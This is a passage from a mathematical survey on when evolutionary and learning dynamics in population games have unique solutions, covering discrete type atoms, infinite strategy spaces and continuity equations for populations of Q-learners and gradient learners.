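If a population has finitely many types, each is an atom, meaning a single type with positive mass. When x̄ passes the threshold of such a type, all its agents change their best response at once, and Assumption 3 fails. Suppose that half the agents have threshold 0.4 and the other half 0.6. The aggregate share then moves toward 0 when it is below 0.4, toward one half when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and toward 1 when it is above 0.6. A share of 0.45 moves to 0.5 along 0.5 − 0.05e^(−t), so the equilibrium at 0.5 is stable, whereas it was unstable when thresholds were uniform. Solutions that start at 0.4 or 0.6 are not unique. From 0.4, the share can fall to 0.15 or rise to 0.46 by time 1, or it can stay at 0.4 for any length of time before falling or rising.

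Solutions to such equations are usually defined in Filippov's sense. Where the velocity jumps, a Filippov solution may take any weighted average of the velocities arbitrarily close by, ignoring values that occur only on a negligible set of states. If no two types have the same threshold, this is equivalent to letting the indifferent agents split in any way.

Filippov solutions exist under mild conditions, but they need not be unique. Cortés gives a sufficient condition for uniqueness, which is that, near every state, there is a number L such that

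[V(x) − V(y)] · (x − y) ≤ L |x − y|²

for almost all x and y. This one-sided Lipschitz condition limits how fast two trajectories can separate, but not how fast they can approach each other. For a single share, it permits the velocity to jump down as the share rises, but not to jump up. Identical agents who prefer the rarer strategy therefore satisfy it, and identical agents who prefer the common one do not.

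Some upward jumps still leave the solution unique. In the threshold example with six equal groups, whose thresholds are 0.25, 0.35, ..., 0.75, the share's velocity changes from −0.017 to −0.183 as the share falls through 0.35. This violates the one-sided condition, but the velocity is negative on both sides, so the share can neither stop at 0.35 nor turn back, and the solution is unique. *Discontinuous integro-differential equations and sliding mode control* (2025) calls the one-sided condition rather conservative and gives separate uniqueness theorems for trajectories that slide along a discontinuity and for those that cross it. The share crosses a discontinuity when it falls through 0.35, and the population in Hofbauer's game slides when it moves along the tie between strategies 2 and 3.

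A population that mixes conformists and nonconformists can have both attracting and repelling jumps. An example in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* has 60% nonconformists with threshold 0.85, 30% conformists with threshold 0.75 and 10% conformists with threshold 0.35. Its equilibria are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85, measured as the share choosing A. A share that starts at 0.75, a conformist threshold, can stay there, fall toward 0.7 or rise to 0.85. A share that starts at 0.8 reaches 0.85 at time 0.29 and stays there, because the nonconformists would leave A if the share were any higher and join if it were any lower. At 0.85, three quarters of the revising nonconformists choose A.

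Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that this pattern is general, provided that all thresholds are different and none equals a share of A-players that could arise if, within each group, everyone played the same strategy. Equilibria at conformist thresholds are unstable, all others are stable, and the share always converges to an equilibrium. (Finite populations can keep fluctuating around a nonconformist threshold.) If a group of conformists and a group of nonconformists have the same threshold, the share may settle there with the A-players divided between the two groups in different proportions, so there is a continuum of equilibria.

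An atom causes no problem if its agents never change their best response. Ely and Sandholm allow for atoms of agents who have a dominant strategy, such as employees whose company requires them to use the messaging service. Other atoms cause a problem only if they make the velocity change from negative to positive. Suppose that 10% of the agents have the same threshold and the rest are spread uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8. If the common threshold is 0.3, the share falls at a rate of 0.15 just below 0.3 and 0.05 just above it, so its path through 0.3 is unique. If the common threshold is 0.5, the share falls at a rate of 0.05 just below 0.5 and rises at the same rate just above it. A share that starts at exactly 0.5 can then be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.56 at time 1.

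Replacing a continuum of types with a few groups, as in a simulation, can therefore create equilibria that look stable but are unstable in the original model. With the six groups above, half the agents prefer A whenever the share is between 0.45 and 0.55, so every trajectory that starts in this range goes to 0.5. Under uniform thresholds, every trajectory that starts in this range moves away from 0.5, except the one that starts there. With sixty groups, the false region of stability shrinks to between 0.495 and 0.505.

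## Proving them when there are infinitely many strategies

So far, agents have chosen from a finite list of strategies, but a price, an effort or a waiting time can take any value in a range. In a continuous version of the threshold example, each user of the messaging service chooses a level of use x between 0 and 1. Type θ gets x(x̄ − θ), where x̄ is now the average level of use, so full use and no use give the same payoffs as A and B did. The state of such a population is a probability measure P, where P(C) is the share of agents whose strategy lies in the set C. This state is infinite-dimensional even if all agents have the same type.

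### Small moves that count as large ones

Joint strategy distributions always have a density over types, but they may not have one over strategies, because everyone can choose the same strategy. No single reference measure covers all these cases. Any finite measure puts positive mass on at most countably many levels of use, so some level c has zero mass, and a population where everyone chooses c has no density with respect to that measure.

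Total variation also doesn't measure how far a point mass moves. Suppose everyone moves from 0.50 to 0.51. The first level loses a mass of 1 and the second gains a mass of 1, so the distance is 2, the largest possible. It would still be 2 if everyone moved to 0.500001. If instead 1% of the agents moved from 0.50 to 1, the distance would be 0.02. In the Prokhorov metric, which corresponds to weak convergence, the first two moves have lengths 0.01 and 0.000001.

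Oechssler and Riedel (2001), in *Evolutionary dynamics on infinite strategy spaces*, defend the strict measure on evolutionary grounds. Turning one uniform population into another requires every member to mutate, which would be very rare. This argument is less convincing for prices, since a rise in costs can lead every firm to add a cent at once.

A population can therefore converge on a strategy without getting any closer to it in total variation. If levels of use are spread evenly between 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d, the distance to a population in which everyone chooses 0.5 is 2 for every d > 0.

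### The proof for imitators

In the replicator dynamic, the mass on a set of strategies grows according to how much those strategies earn above the average:

P′(C) = ∫_C g_P(x) P(dx), with g_P(x) = π(x, P) − π̄(P).

Oechssler and Riedel study agents who meet in random pairs, so π(x, P) is the average of a two-player payoff f(x, y) over the opponents' strategies y. Bomze had already shown that the dynamic is well defined if the growth rate g_P is Lipschitz continuous in P. Oechssler and Riedel prove that a bounded f is enough for random pairs. Exactly one trajectory then starts from each distribution, even if f is discontinuous.

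Payoffs in economic games often jump. In the Nash demand game, two people each claim part of a resource of size 1, and they get what they claim only if the claims add up to at most 1. An agent who claims 0.50 gets 0.50 if everyone else claims 0.50, and nothing if everyone else claims 0.51. The Prokhorov distance between these two populations is 0.01, so the payoff changes by 50 times the distance, and this ratio grows without limit as the second claim approaches 0.50. The total variation distance is 2, so the ratio is only 0.25. In general, if f never exceeds M in size, replacing P by Q changes every payoff by at most M‖P − Q‖. This bound holds even when f is discontinuous, so the stricter total variation metric allows discontinuous payoffs.

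The average payoff can change by up to 2M‖P − Q‖, because the population supplies both the players and their opponents. The growth rate g_P therefore changes by at most 3M‖P − Q‖, and its size is at most 2M.

To compare the velocities of P and Q, it helps to have densities. Oechssler and Riedel create them with an artificial reference measure, R = (P + Q)/2. It puts mass wherever P or Q does, so both have densities with respect to it, p and q. If everyone chooses 0.50 in P and 0.51 in Q, then R puts half its mass on each level, p is 2 at 0.50 and 0 at 0.51, and q is the reverse. The difference between the velocities has the density

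g_P p − g_Q q = (g_P − g_Q) p + g_Q (p − q).

Averaged over R, the first term is at most 3M‖P − Q‖ in size and the second at most 2M‖P − Q‖, so the velocity is Lipschitz continuous with constant 5M. R depends on the pair of populations, but it does not appear in the bound, so the same constant works for all pairs.

As in Zusai's proof, the velocity must also be defined for signed measures. For these, it can grow faster than linearly in ‖P‖, because the average payoff is already quadratic in P. Oechssler and Riedel therefore multiply the velocity by 2 − ‖P‖ when ‖P‖ is below 2, and set it to zero otherwise. This allows them to apply the Picard–Lindelöf theorem without changing the velocities of genuine populations, for which the factor is 1.

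A lemma of Bomze's shows that the trajectory consists of genuine populations. It gives the density of the population at time t relative to the starting one:

dP_t/dP_0 (x) = exp(∫_0^t g_{P_u}(x) du).

This factor is always positive, so no mass becomes negative. The formula also shows that the starting distribution is a reference measure for the distribution at every later time, so a population of imitators that starts without a point mass never forms one.

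For example, suppose that a level of use x has payoff −(x − 0.5)², whatever others do, and that the population starts evenly spread from 0 to 1. By time 50, its distribution is close to a normal one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The Prokhorov distance between this distribution and the one where everyone chooses 0.5 is about 0.15, but the total variation distance is 2 and stays at 2. If 1% of the agents had started at exactly 0.5, their share would grow toward 1, and the population would converge in total variation too.

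### Rules that need a list of candidates

Imitators find strategies by looking at other agents. If agents can also adopt strategies that nobody uses, the model must specify how often they consider each one. Lahkar and Riedel (2014), in *The Continuous Logit Dynamic and Price Dispersion*, present a general equation, due to Cheung, that does this with a candidate measure κ:

P′(C) = ∫_S ∫_C ρ(y, x) κ(dx) P(dy) − ∫_C ∫_S ρ(x, y) κ(dy) P(dx).

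Here S is the set of all strategies and ρ(y, x) is the rate of switching from y to x when x is a candidate. When κ = P, agents consider each strategy in proportion to its current use, and suitable switching rates give the replicator dynamic.

Under pairwise comparison, agents switch at a rate that depends on the gain in payoff. If κ is uniform on [0, 1] and every level of use between 0.4 and 0.5 would raise an agent's payoff by 0.2, the agent moves into that range at rate 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If only a single level were better, nobody would switch to it, because its κ-mass is zero. *Pairwise comparison dynamics for games with continuous strategy space* (Cheung, 2014) proves that such dynamics are well defined under mild Lipschitz conditions. A general population game needs some condition of this kind, because the bound M‖P − Q‖ relied on random pairs.

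In *Brown-von Neumann-Nash Dynamics*, Hofbauer, Oechssler and Riedel (2005) let agents switch to any strategy that earns more than the average, at a rate proportional to the excess and to κ. When agents are matched in random pairs, bounded payoffs again guarantee that a solution exists and is unique. Replacing negative excesses with zero never makes a change in payoffs larger, so the Lipschitz bound still holds.

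The choice of κ can still affect where the population goes. In the war of attrition, two players compete for a prize by waiting, which reduces their payoffs, and the one who waits longer wins. In equilibrium, some agents plan to wait until the last possible moment, and none plan to give up shortly before it. If κ is uniform, the last moment has mass zero, so revising agents never choose it. Hofbauer and colleagues therefore add a small point mass there and prove that every trajectory then converges to the equilibrium.

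They also prove that, if f is Lipschitz continuous, trajectories that start close together in the weak sense stay close over any finite period. The total variation bound does not give this. A modeller who rounds every price to the nearest cent may have moved the population by the maximum distance of 2, and then the bound is useless. (The paper describes the signed measures as a Banach space under its weak distance, which is wrong for a continuum of strategies. Adding pairs of opposite unit masses that are closer and closer together gives a sequence that settles down in this distance but has no signed measure as its limit. The theorems survive, because the existence proof uses total variation and the continuity estimate does not need limits.)

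Logit agents choose x with density

exp(π(x, P)/η) / ∫_S exp(π(y, P)/η) dy.

Lahkar and Riedel assume that payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz continuous in total variation, including for signed measures of size up to 2. The strategy set is bounded, so the denominator of the choice density stays finite and away from zero, and the density is Lipschitz continuous in P. The rest of the proof uses the same factor 2 − ‖P‖. *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets* (Perkins and Leslie, 2014) extends the logit dynamic to several players, each with their own continuous set of actions.

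### Stability depends on the rule and the distance

With finitely many strategies, a strict equilibrium, in which any lone deviator earns less, is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. Oechssler and Riedel show that this can fail with a continuum of strategies. Suppose playing x against y earns f(x, y) = −x⁴ + 4xy, for strategies from −1 to 1. If everyone plays 0, a lone deviator to x loses x⁴. But if 1% of the population plays 0.1, those agents earn 0.0003, the others earn 0, and the share playing 0.1 grows until everyone plays it. On a grid with steps of 0.1, deviating from 0 to the next point raises an agent's payoff only if more than 0.25% of the population does it. With steps of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0025%. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable on every grid, but the share of deviators it can withstand approaches zero as the grid gets finer.

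The same equilibrium can also be stable under one rule and unstable under another. If f(x, y) = −x² + axy with a above 2, a population in which everyone plays 0 is stable in total variation under the replicator dynamic. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, agents leave 0 for nearby strategies with slightly higher payoffs, and the average strategy drifts away. If a is below 2, the average returns to 0 and the population converges to 0, but only weakly, because the point mass at 0 still disperses.

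### What a strongly convex penalty contributes

Exact best responses may not exist when there are infinitely many strategies. Lahkar and Riedel use Burdett and Judd's model of price dispersion, in which some buyers see one price and the rest see two and take the lower. Suppose that half the buyers are of each kind and that every firm charges 0.8. A firm that also charges 0.8 earns 0.8. If it charges slightly less, it wins every comparison and earns 1.5 times its price, which is 1.185 at 0.79 and 1.1985 at 0.799. Its profit can get arbitrarily close to 1.2 but never reaches it, so there is no best price. Logit choice does not require one. With noise 0.05, 95% of the firms revising their price choose one between 0.7 and 0.8.

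Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy (2021), in *Generalized Perturbed Best Response Dynamics with a Continuum of Strategies*, study regularised best responses for identical agents with a continuum of strategies. An agent now chooses the distribution q that maximises

∫ π(x, P) q(dx) − ε v(q),

where the regulariser, or penalty, v is infinite for any q without a density. The penalty must again be strongly convex. In particular, the penalty of an equal mixture of q and r must be lower than the average of their penalties by at least γ‖q − r‖²/8, for some fixed γ above zero. It must also be lower semicontinuous, which means that it cannot jump up at the limit of a sequence.

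Together these properties guarantee exactly one best choice. Take a sequence of choices whose penalised payoffs approach their supremum. If choices far along the sequence were still far apart, mixing two of them would give more than the supremum, which is impossible. The sequence therefore converges in total variation, and its limit attains the maximum by lower semicontinuity. Two different maximisers are impossible for the same reason. Without a penalty, the argument fails for the prices 0.79, 0.799 and so on, which are at distance 2 from each other and approach a price that earns only 0.8.

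The best choice still changes in total variation by at most 1/(εγ) times the largest change in any strategy's payoff, however many strategies there are. For the Shannon penalty, γ is 1.

### Infinitely many strategies and types together

*Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics*, by Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, gives conditions under which solutions exist for finitely many populations of imitators, each with its own payoffs and its own strategy set, which may be infinite. A continuum of types requires a measure over pairs of types and strategies, and this measure may have no density even if the distribution of types has one. For example, if each type θ chooses the level of use θ, the whole population lies on a diagonal line, which has zero area.

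Mukherjee and Roy (2024), in *Perturbed Bayesian Best Response Dynamic in Continuum Games*, study this case for agents who maximise a perturbed payoff. They prove that each initial state has a unique solution, which depends continuously on that state. They also prove that perturbed equilibria exist and converge to Bayesian equilibria of the original game.

The bound above helps explain why having many types causes no new difficulty for such agents. If payoffs meet Zusai's condition for all strategies at once, with average sensitivity L̄_F, the perturbed best responses change on average by at most L̄_F/(εγ) times the distance the population moves. Agents who revise at rate 1 also leave their current strategies at that rate, which adds 1, so the velocity has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L̄_F/(εγ). In the continuous messaging example, L̄_F is again 1/2, so with the Shannon penalty and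 ε = 0.1 the constant is at most 6.

Mukherjee and Roy prove that solutions converge to perturbed equilibria in Bayesian potential games and Bayesian negative semidefinite games. The continuous messaging example, like the threshold example, is a Bayesian potential game but not a Bayesian negative semidefinite game. If the service instead became congested, so that type θ got a payoff of x(1 − x̄ − θ), the game would belong to both classes.

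Even with convergence, the choice of penalty may affect which equilibrium a population approaches. In the 2025 thesis, Mukherjee simulates identical firms that choose quantities and have linear costs. When the market price equals the unit cost, every quantity earns the same, so many distributions of quantities are equilibria. Populations with the Shannon, Tsallis and Burg penalties start from the same distribution but seem to approach different equilibria as ε shrinks.

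The thesis also contains the 2024 results for many types. It goes beyond them by studying equilibrium selection, but only for identical agents. In potential games with random revisions, the long-run distribution concentrates on the equilibrium with the highest potential as the noise vanishes and the grid of strategies becomes finer.

### Exact best responses

Without a penalty, differences between types may no longer be enough to make the velocity Lipschitz continuous. They are enough in the continuous messaging example, because the best level of use is always 0 or 1, as in the threshold example. But suppose that use at level x also takes effort, which lowers the payoff by x²/2. The best level is then x̄ − θ for types below x̄ and 0 for the rest. If x̄ rises from 0.60 to 0.61, 68% of the agents change their best response, by at most 0.01. The distance between the two joint distributions of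 best responses is 1.37, and it would still be 1.33 if x̄ rose by only a millionth. The velocity of the joint distribution is therefore discontinuous in total variation.

Diversity still helps with the overall distribution of use. When x̄ is 0.60, a third of the best responses are 0 and the rest are spread evenly up to 0.4. When x̄ is 0.61, slightly fewer are 0 and the rest extend to 0.41. The two distributions are only 0.033 apart, because one type's new best level is another type's old one. The equation for the overall distribution is Lipschitz continuous and has a unique solution. That solution determines the path of x̄, and therefore what each type chooses whenever it revises.

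Even so, the behaviour of a single type has no velocity in total variation while x̄ is moving. Agents of that type who revise during a short interval spread over a short range of levels, which puts them at distance 2 from a group gathered at one level. The equation for each type therefore holds only in a weak sense, for averages of continuous functions of the level of use. This route also requires payoffs to depend only on the overall distribution. If users care about who else uses the service, the modeller can no longer solve for the overall distribution first. If firms can gain by undercutting each other, there may be no best response to put into the equation.

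## Writing the equation for learners with memory

The agents considered so far keep no record of past payoffs. Their switching rates depend on their types, their current strategies and the current payoffs, so the joint strategy distribution describes the population completely. Reinforcement learners do keep a record, so two of them with the same type and the same behaviour can respond to the same payoff in opposite ways. The model must therefore track what each learner remembers, such as payoff estimates, beliefs or regrets. The state is then a distribution over these numbers, and it is infinite-dimensional even when there are only two strategies and everybody has the same payoffs.

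### What a Q-learner remembers

Q-learning is one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the payoff from each strategy, known as a Q-value. When it plays s and gets a payoff of r, it replaces its estimate q_s with

(1 − α) q_s + α r,

where α is the learning rate. Its other estimates stay the same. It chooses by the softmax rule, which is the logit rule applied to the estimates instead of the true payoffs:

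p_s(q) = exp(q_s/η) / ∑_k exp(q_k/η).

In this setting the noise η usually goes by the name of temperature. (Some authors use the word for 1/η, so that a higher temperature means less exploration.)

Suppose that 60% of the population play A in the threshold example, so that A pays 0.3 to an agent with threshold 0.3, and that η = 0.1. One learner of this type has estimates of 0.2 for A and 0 for B, and another has estimates of 0.5 and 0.3. The gap between the estimates is 0.2 for both, so both play A 88% of the time. The first learner underestimates A, and its gap grows at an average rate of 0.088α. The second overestimates both strategies. It plays A more often than B, so its estimate of A falls faster and its gap shrinks at an average rate of 0.140α. The first learner therefore becomes more likely to play A and the second less likely, even though they currently play A with the same probability.

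### An equation for the density of Q-values

Let f(q, t) be the density of learners with estimates q at time t. *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) derives an equation for f by following the population average of an arbitrary smooth function φ(q).

During a short time δ, a learner with estimates q plays s with probability p_s(q), and this moves q_s by δα(R_s − q_s), where R_s is the current payoff from s. The average velocity of q_s is therefore

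v_s(q, f) = α p_s(q) [R_s(x̄) − q_s].

The randomness in which strategy the learner tries affects the average of φ only through terms of order δ². These disappear when we divide by δ and let δ go to 0, which leaves

d/dt ∫ φ f dq = ∫ f ∑_s v_s (∂φ/∂q_s) dq.

Integration by parts moves the derivatives from φ to f v_s. Since the result holds for every φ,

∂f/∂t + ∑_s ∂(f v_s)/∂q_s = 0.

This is a continuity equation, like the one physicists use for the density of a fluid. The mass of learners in a small cell of Q-values changes only when learners flow across its sides. The equation is nonlinear because the velocities depend on the payoffs, and the payoffs depend on the aggregate shares x̄_s = ∫ p_s(q) f(q, t) dq, which are averages over the density f itself.

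If all learners start with the same estimates, their estimates stay equal under the continuity equation, which reduces to one ordinary differential equation per strategy, q_s′ = α p_s(q)(R_s − q_s). The terms of order δ² describe how chance makes these learners' estimates spread apart, and these terms matter more when the learning rate is large.

### Why the average learner misleads

Replacing the density with a single learner who has the average estimates can give the wrong strategy distribution. Suppose that half the population has a Q-value gap of 3 in favour of the first strategy, half has a gap of −1, and the temperature is 1. The two groups choose the first strategy with probabilities of 95% and 27%, so 61% of the population choose it. A learner with the average gap of 1 would choose it with probability 73%.

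Gaps of 0.3 and −0.1 at a temperature of 0.1 give the same percentages, and these gaps could easily occur in the threshold example. For an agent with threshold 0.65, A is worse than B when 61% play A and better when 73% do. The average learner therefore gives the wrong direction of learning for this type as well as the wrong share.

A common correction adds half the variance of the gap times the curvature of the softmax function at the average gap. Here the variance is 4 and the curvature is −0.091, so the correction of −0.18 lowers the estimate to 55%. This is now too low, but the error is about half as large as before. The correction works well only when the spread of the learners' gaps is small compared with the temperature.

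An older shortcut tracks choice probabilities instead of Q-values. Tuyls and colleagues, and Sato and Crutchfield, showed that softmax Q-learners follow a version of the replicator dynamic with an added term for exploration. Hu and colleagues point out that this implicitly treats learners as updating every estimate at every step, whereas a standard Q-learner updates only the estimate for the strategy it has just played. If every estimate is updated, the gap between the estimates for strategies A and B changes at rate α(R_A − R_B − gap). This rate does not depend on the level of the estimates, so choice probabilities are enough to describe each learner. The approximation is accurate if learners play many times between updates.

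Hu and colleagues compared both equations with 100 simulation runs of 1,000 agents choosing between Mac and Windows computers, where Mac becomes more attractive as more people use it. In one version, the payoff from Windows changed during the run and the agents started with varied estimates. The replicator model predicted that everyone would soon use Mac, but in all 100 runs everyone ended up with Windows, as the continuity equation predicted. In a different game, the replicator model got the speed of learning wrong even when all agents started with the same estimates.

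In another setting, about 25% of agents started with Mac. Mac's share fell for about 50 steps before rising, even though Mac has a higher payoff than Windows once 20% use it. Again, only the continuity equation reproduced this. Such a fall can happen when learners correct their estimate of Windows faster than their estimate of Mac. Suppose everyone starts with estimates of −0.5 for Mac and −0.13 for Windows and 1/η = 3, so that 25% choose Mac. The actual payoffs are 0.75 for Mac and 0.625 for Windows, so both estimates are far too low. But learners try Windows three times as often, so its estimate rises at 0.57α while Mac's rises at 0.31α, and the population moves toward Windows. When Hu and colleagues let the simulated agents explore more, the initial fall disappeared.

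### Learning rates as coordinates that do not move

Fixed types fit into the continuity equation as extra coordinates. If learners differ in their thresholds θ and learning rates α, the density becomes f(q, θ, α, t), and the velocity is zero in the directions of θ and α. The equation keeps its form,

∂f/∂t + ∑_s ∂(f v_s)/∂q_s = 0, with v_s = α p_s(q) [R_s(x̄, θ) − q_s],

and contains no derivatives with respect to θ or α. Learners with different learning rates share the same aggregate payoffs but never turn into one another, so the distribution of types stays constant.

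The general theorem in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) gives a continuity equation for any learners who respond only to rewards, but it requires all agents to have the same learning rate and temperature. Including these parameters in each agent's state removes this restriction, because all agents then follow the same rule, applied to a longer list of numbers.

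The 2020 paper tests the equation for Q-learning, for gradient ascent, and for Cross learning, in which agents adjust their choice probabilities directly. It uses five versions of three games, with 100 simulations of 1,000 agents for each. Average behaviour in the simulations follows the equation closely. The learning rules lead to different outcomes. If slightly too few agents start with Mac, everyone ends up with Windows under Cross learning and gradient ascent, but not under Q-learning. In a public goods game where defecting always pays 0.5 more than cooperating, Q-learners defect only about 70% of the time in the long run, because softmax choice gives the worse strategy a positive probability even after their estimates have become accurate.

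Differences in learning rates alone can reverse the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a learner's payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1. A learner's state consists of its reciprocity, the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperates, and its forgiveness, the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects. Each learner changes its state in the direction that most improves its average payoff against the whole population, at a speed proportional to its learning rate.

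Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with random initial strategies. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting, with payoffs near 0. When learning rates were spread uniformly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population approached a strategy that always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Payoffs were close to 0.5, the most the population can achieve.

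At first, learning reduces both reciprocity and forgiveness, and fast learners lose both and become defectors. Against a population of defectors, a learner's forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as its reciprocity, because its partners almost never cooperate and its response to cooperation hardly matters. Slow learners change mostly during this later period, so many still have high reciprocity when their forgiveness is gone. They then make cooperation advantageous for everyone else. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave all agents the same low learning rate from that point on, the population still became cooperative. Varied learning rates therefore matter only early on, when they keep some reciprocal strategies in the population. Small random errors in learning can do this too, even if everyone has the same learning rate.

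### Measuring how far learners have to move

To prove that a continuity equation has a solution, we need a distance between populations of learners. Total variation doesn't work here because, as with a continuum of strategies, even the smallest shift of a point mass counts as the largest possible distance. A population of learners who all start with the same estimates would therefore have no velocity.

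The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far learners move. To compare two populations μ and ν, pair each learner in one with a learner in the other, and choose the pairing that makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible. In symbols,

W(μ, ν) = inf_γ ∫ |z − z′| γ(dz, dz′),

where z and z′ are the states of two paired learners and γ ranges over all possible pairings. (A pairing may split the learners at one point among several partners.) If |z − z′| adds up the differences in all coordinates, a rise of 0.01 in every learner's estimate of A has length 0.01. If only 1% of the learners change an estimate, by 0.5, the distance is 0.005.

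If the values of a function φ for any two learners differ by at most L times the distance between them, then its averages over two populations differ by at most L · W, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the populations, because the bound holds for each matched pair of learners. With two strategies, the softmax probability of A changes by at most 1/(4η) times the change in the estimates. At η = 0.1, two populations at a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 therefore differ by at most 0.025 in the share playing A.

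On a closed and bounded set of states, convergence in this distance is the same as weak convergence. Every Cauchy sequence of populations also converges to a population, so the proof does not need signed measures.

### Existence along individual paths

The proof follows individual learners instead of solving for the density directly. This approach is standard in the theory of interacting particles, where Dobrushin used an argument of this kind in 1979 for an equation from plasma physics.

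Start by guessing the whole future path of the population, ν_t. The payoffs at every future time are then known, and each learner's state solves an ordinary differential equation of its own, z′ = v(z, ν_t). Suppose that there are constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for two learners z and z′ of the same type and any two populations ν and ν′,

|v(z, ν) − v(z′, ν)| ≤ L₁ |z − z′| and |v(z, ν) − v(z, ν′)| ≤ L₂ W(ν, ν′).

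The condition with L₁ gives each learner exactly one path, by the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. Moving every learner in the starting population along its path produces a new path of populations, μ_t. The guess ν_t is correct if it equals μ_t at all times.

Now compare the results of two guesses, ν and ν′. Each learner has two paths that start at the same point, and the distance D between them grows at a rate of at most L₁D + L₂W(ν_t, ν′_t). After a time h, it is at most

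D ≤ (L₂/L₁)(e^(L₁h) − 1) · max W(ν_t, ν′_t).

Pairing each learner with itself is one possible pairing between the two new populations, so the Wasserstein distance between them is no larger than the average of D. If h is short enough, the factor in front of the maximum is below 1, and every round of guessing brings the two paths closer together. Repeated rounds converge to a single path that reproduces itself. The constants are the same everywhere, so we can repeat the argument from time h onward and extend the path to all later times.

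This path satisfies the continuity equation in the weak sense, that is, for averages of smooth functions. It is the only solution, because the learners in any weak solution with a Lipschitz continuous velocity follow the trajectories of that velocity. Any solution therefore reproduces itself, and this is the only path that does.

In the threshold example, suppose every Q-learner's estimate for a strategy starts within 1 of every payoff the strategy could yield. This remains true later, because estimates only move toward payoffs. Changing a learner's own estimates then changes its velocity by at most L₁ = α(1 + 1/(2η)) times the size of the change, and changing the population changes the velocity by at most L₂ = α/(4η) times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new populations. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, these constants are 0.6 and 0.25, and any h below about 2 works. If all learners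 have the same type, the distance between two populations grows no faster than e^((L₁ + L₂)t), so it increases by at most a factor of about 2.3 in one unit of time.

Types make little difference to the proof, because it compares each learner only with itself. The velocity can jump between neighbouring types, as long as the same L₁ and L₂ hold for every type. Learning rates need an upper bound, since both constants are proportional to α.

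The starting population can also contain point masses. If it has a density, so does the population at every later time. Along a learner's path z(t), the density is

f(z(t), t) = f(z(0), 0) exp(−∫_0^t ∇·v du),

where ∇·v is the rate at which the flow spreads nearby learners apart. It falls where learners spread out and rises where they converge, but never becomes negative.

The 2020 and 2022 papers by Hu and colleagues both assume that the population has a smooth density and derive the equation that this density must satisfy. Neither proves that a solution exists. The argument above supplies that proof for softmax Q-learners whose payoffs are Lipschitz continuous in the aggregate shares.

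### Algorithms that break the assumptions

Many reinforcement learners use the ε-greedy rule instead of softmax, which means they pick a strategy at random with a small probability ε and otherwise play the one with the highest estimate. The velocity then jumps when two estimates cross. Suppose an agent with threshold 0.3 starts with estimates of −0.5 for both strategies, 60% of the population play A, and ε = 0.1. If A is slightly ahead, the agent mostly plays A, and A's estimate rises at 0.76α while B's rises at 0.025α. If B is slightly ahead, B's estimate rises at 0.475α and A's at 0.04α. Whichever strategy is ahead increases its lead, so more than one path can start from the tie. Programmers often start all estimates at the same value, so a whole population can start at a tie.

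The original form of regret matching has a similar problem. An agent's regret for a strategy is how much better, on average, that strategy would have done than the agent did. The agent chooses strategies in proportion to their positive regrets. If its regrets are 0.001 for A and 0 for B, it always plays A, and if the two numbers are swapped, it always plays B. An arbitrarily small change in regrets can therefore change its behaviour completely, so no Lipschitz constant exists, a problem that choosing by softmax avoids.

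Payoffs can also violate the condition on L₂. In the El Farol bar game, going to the bar gives a payoff of 1 if fewer than 60% of the population go, and −1 otherwise. Hu and colleagues found in 2020 that their equation matched simulations of this game, even when the limit dropped to 20% and later rose to 50%. However, the velocity of all learners jumps at the limit, so the existence proof doesn't apply, and the numerical match doesn't show whether a classical solution exists.

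Gradient learners are harder to model at the edges of the set of strategies, because a probability cannot fall below 0 and the algorithm has to cut off any step that would take it there. The velocity then jumps at the edge and learners pile up on it, so the population may no longer have a density. Wolfe and Plotkin write down the continuity equation for their learners, but because of this problem they leave open whether a solution exists and is unique. Cutting off steps at the edges of a square never moves two learners further apart, so a version of the path argument may well work.

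The velocity at the boundary can depend on whether the cut-off is applied before or after averaging over partners. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, study gradient learners who meet random partners. Their equation cuts off the effect of each meeting separately and then takes the average. Suppose that half of a learner's partners push one of its probabilities up at rate 1 and half push it down at rate 2. Just above 0, the average velocity is −0.5. At exactly 0, only the upward pushes count, so the velocity is +0.5. No classical solution can start at 0, although a differential inclusion would allow the learner to stay there. Wolfe and Plotkin take the average first, which gives −0.5 both at 0 and just above it, and the cut-off then holds the learner at 0.

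All these equations also require a learner's velocity to depend on the whole population rather than on one particular partner. McAvoy and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. When learners kept the same partner, average payoffs ended slightly above 1. When they met a new random partner at each step, average payoffs rose to 3. Both cases can start with the same density of individual strategies, so that density is not enough to predict the outcome. For fixed pairs, the modeller would need a density over the joint states of two partners.

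With random partners, their equation closely followed the average payoff of 1,000 simulated agents. For this comparison, they used a simpler set of strategies with two probabilities each and divided each probability into 50 intervals.

### Whether differences between learners last

If differences between learners disappear, an average learner eventually describes the population well. The table shows what happens to two learners with the same payoffs but different starting states.

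| Learning rule | What the learner carries | Difference between two learners |
|---|---|---|
| Cross learning | Probability of playing A | Constant, when measured in log-odds |
| Gradient ascent on the probability of A | Probability of playing A | Constant until one of them reaches 0 or 1 |
| Q-learning with softmax | Payoff estimates | Vanishes if payoffs settle down, but slowly for strategies they rarely play |
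| Fictitious play with softmax | Beliefs about others' play | Shrinks in proportion to 1/t |
| Regret matching with softmax | Regrets | Gap between regrets shrinks in proportion to 1/t |

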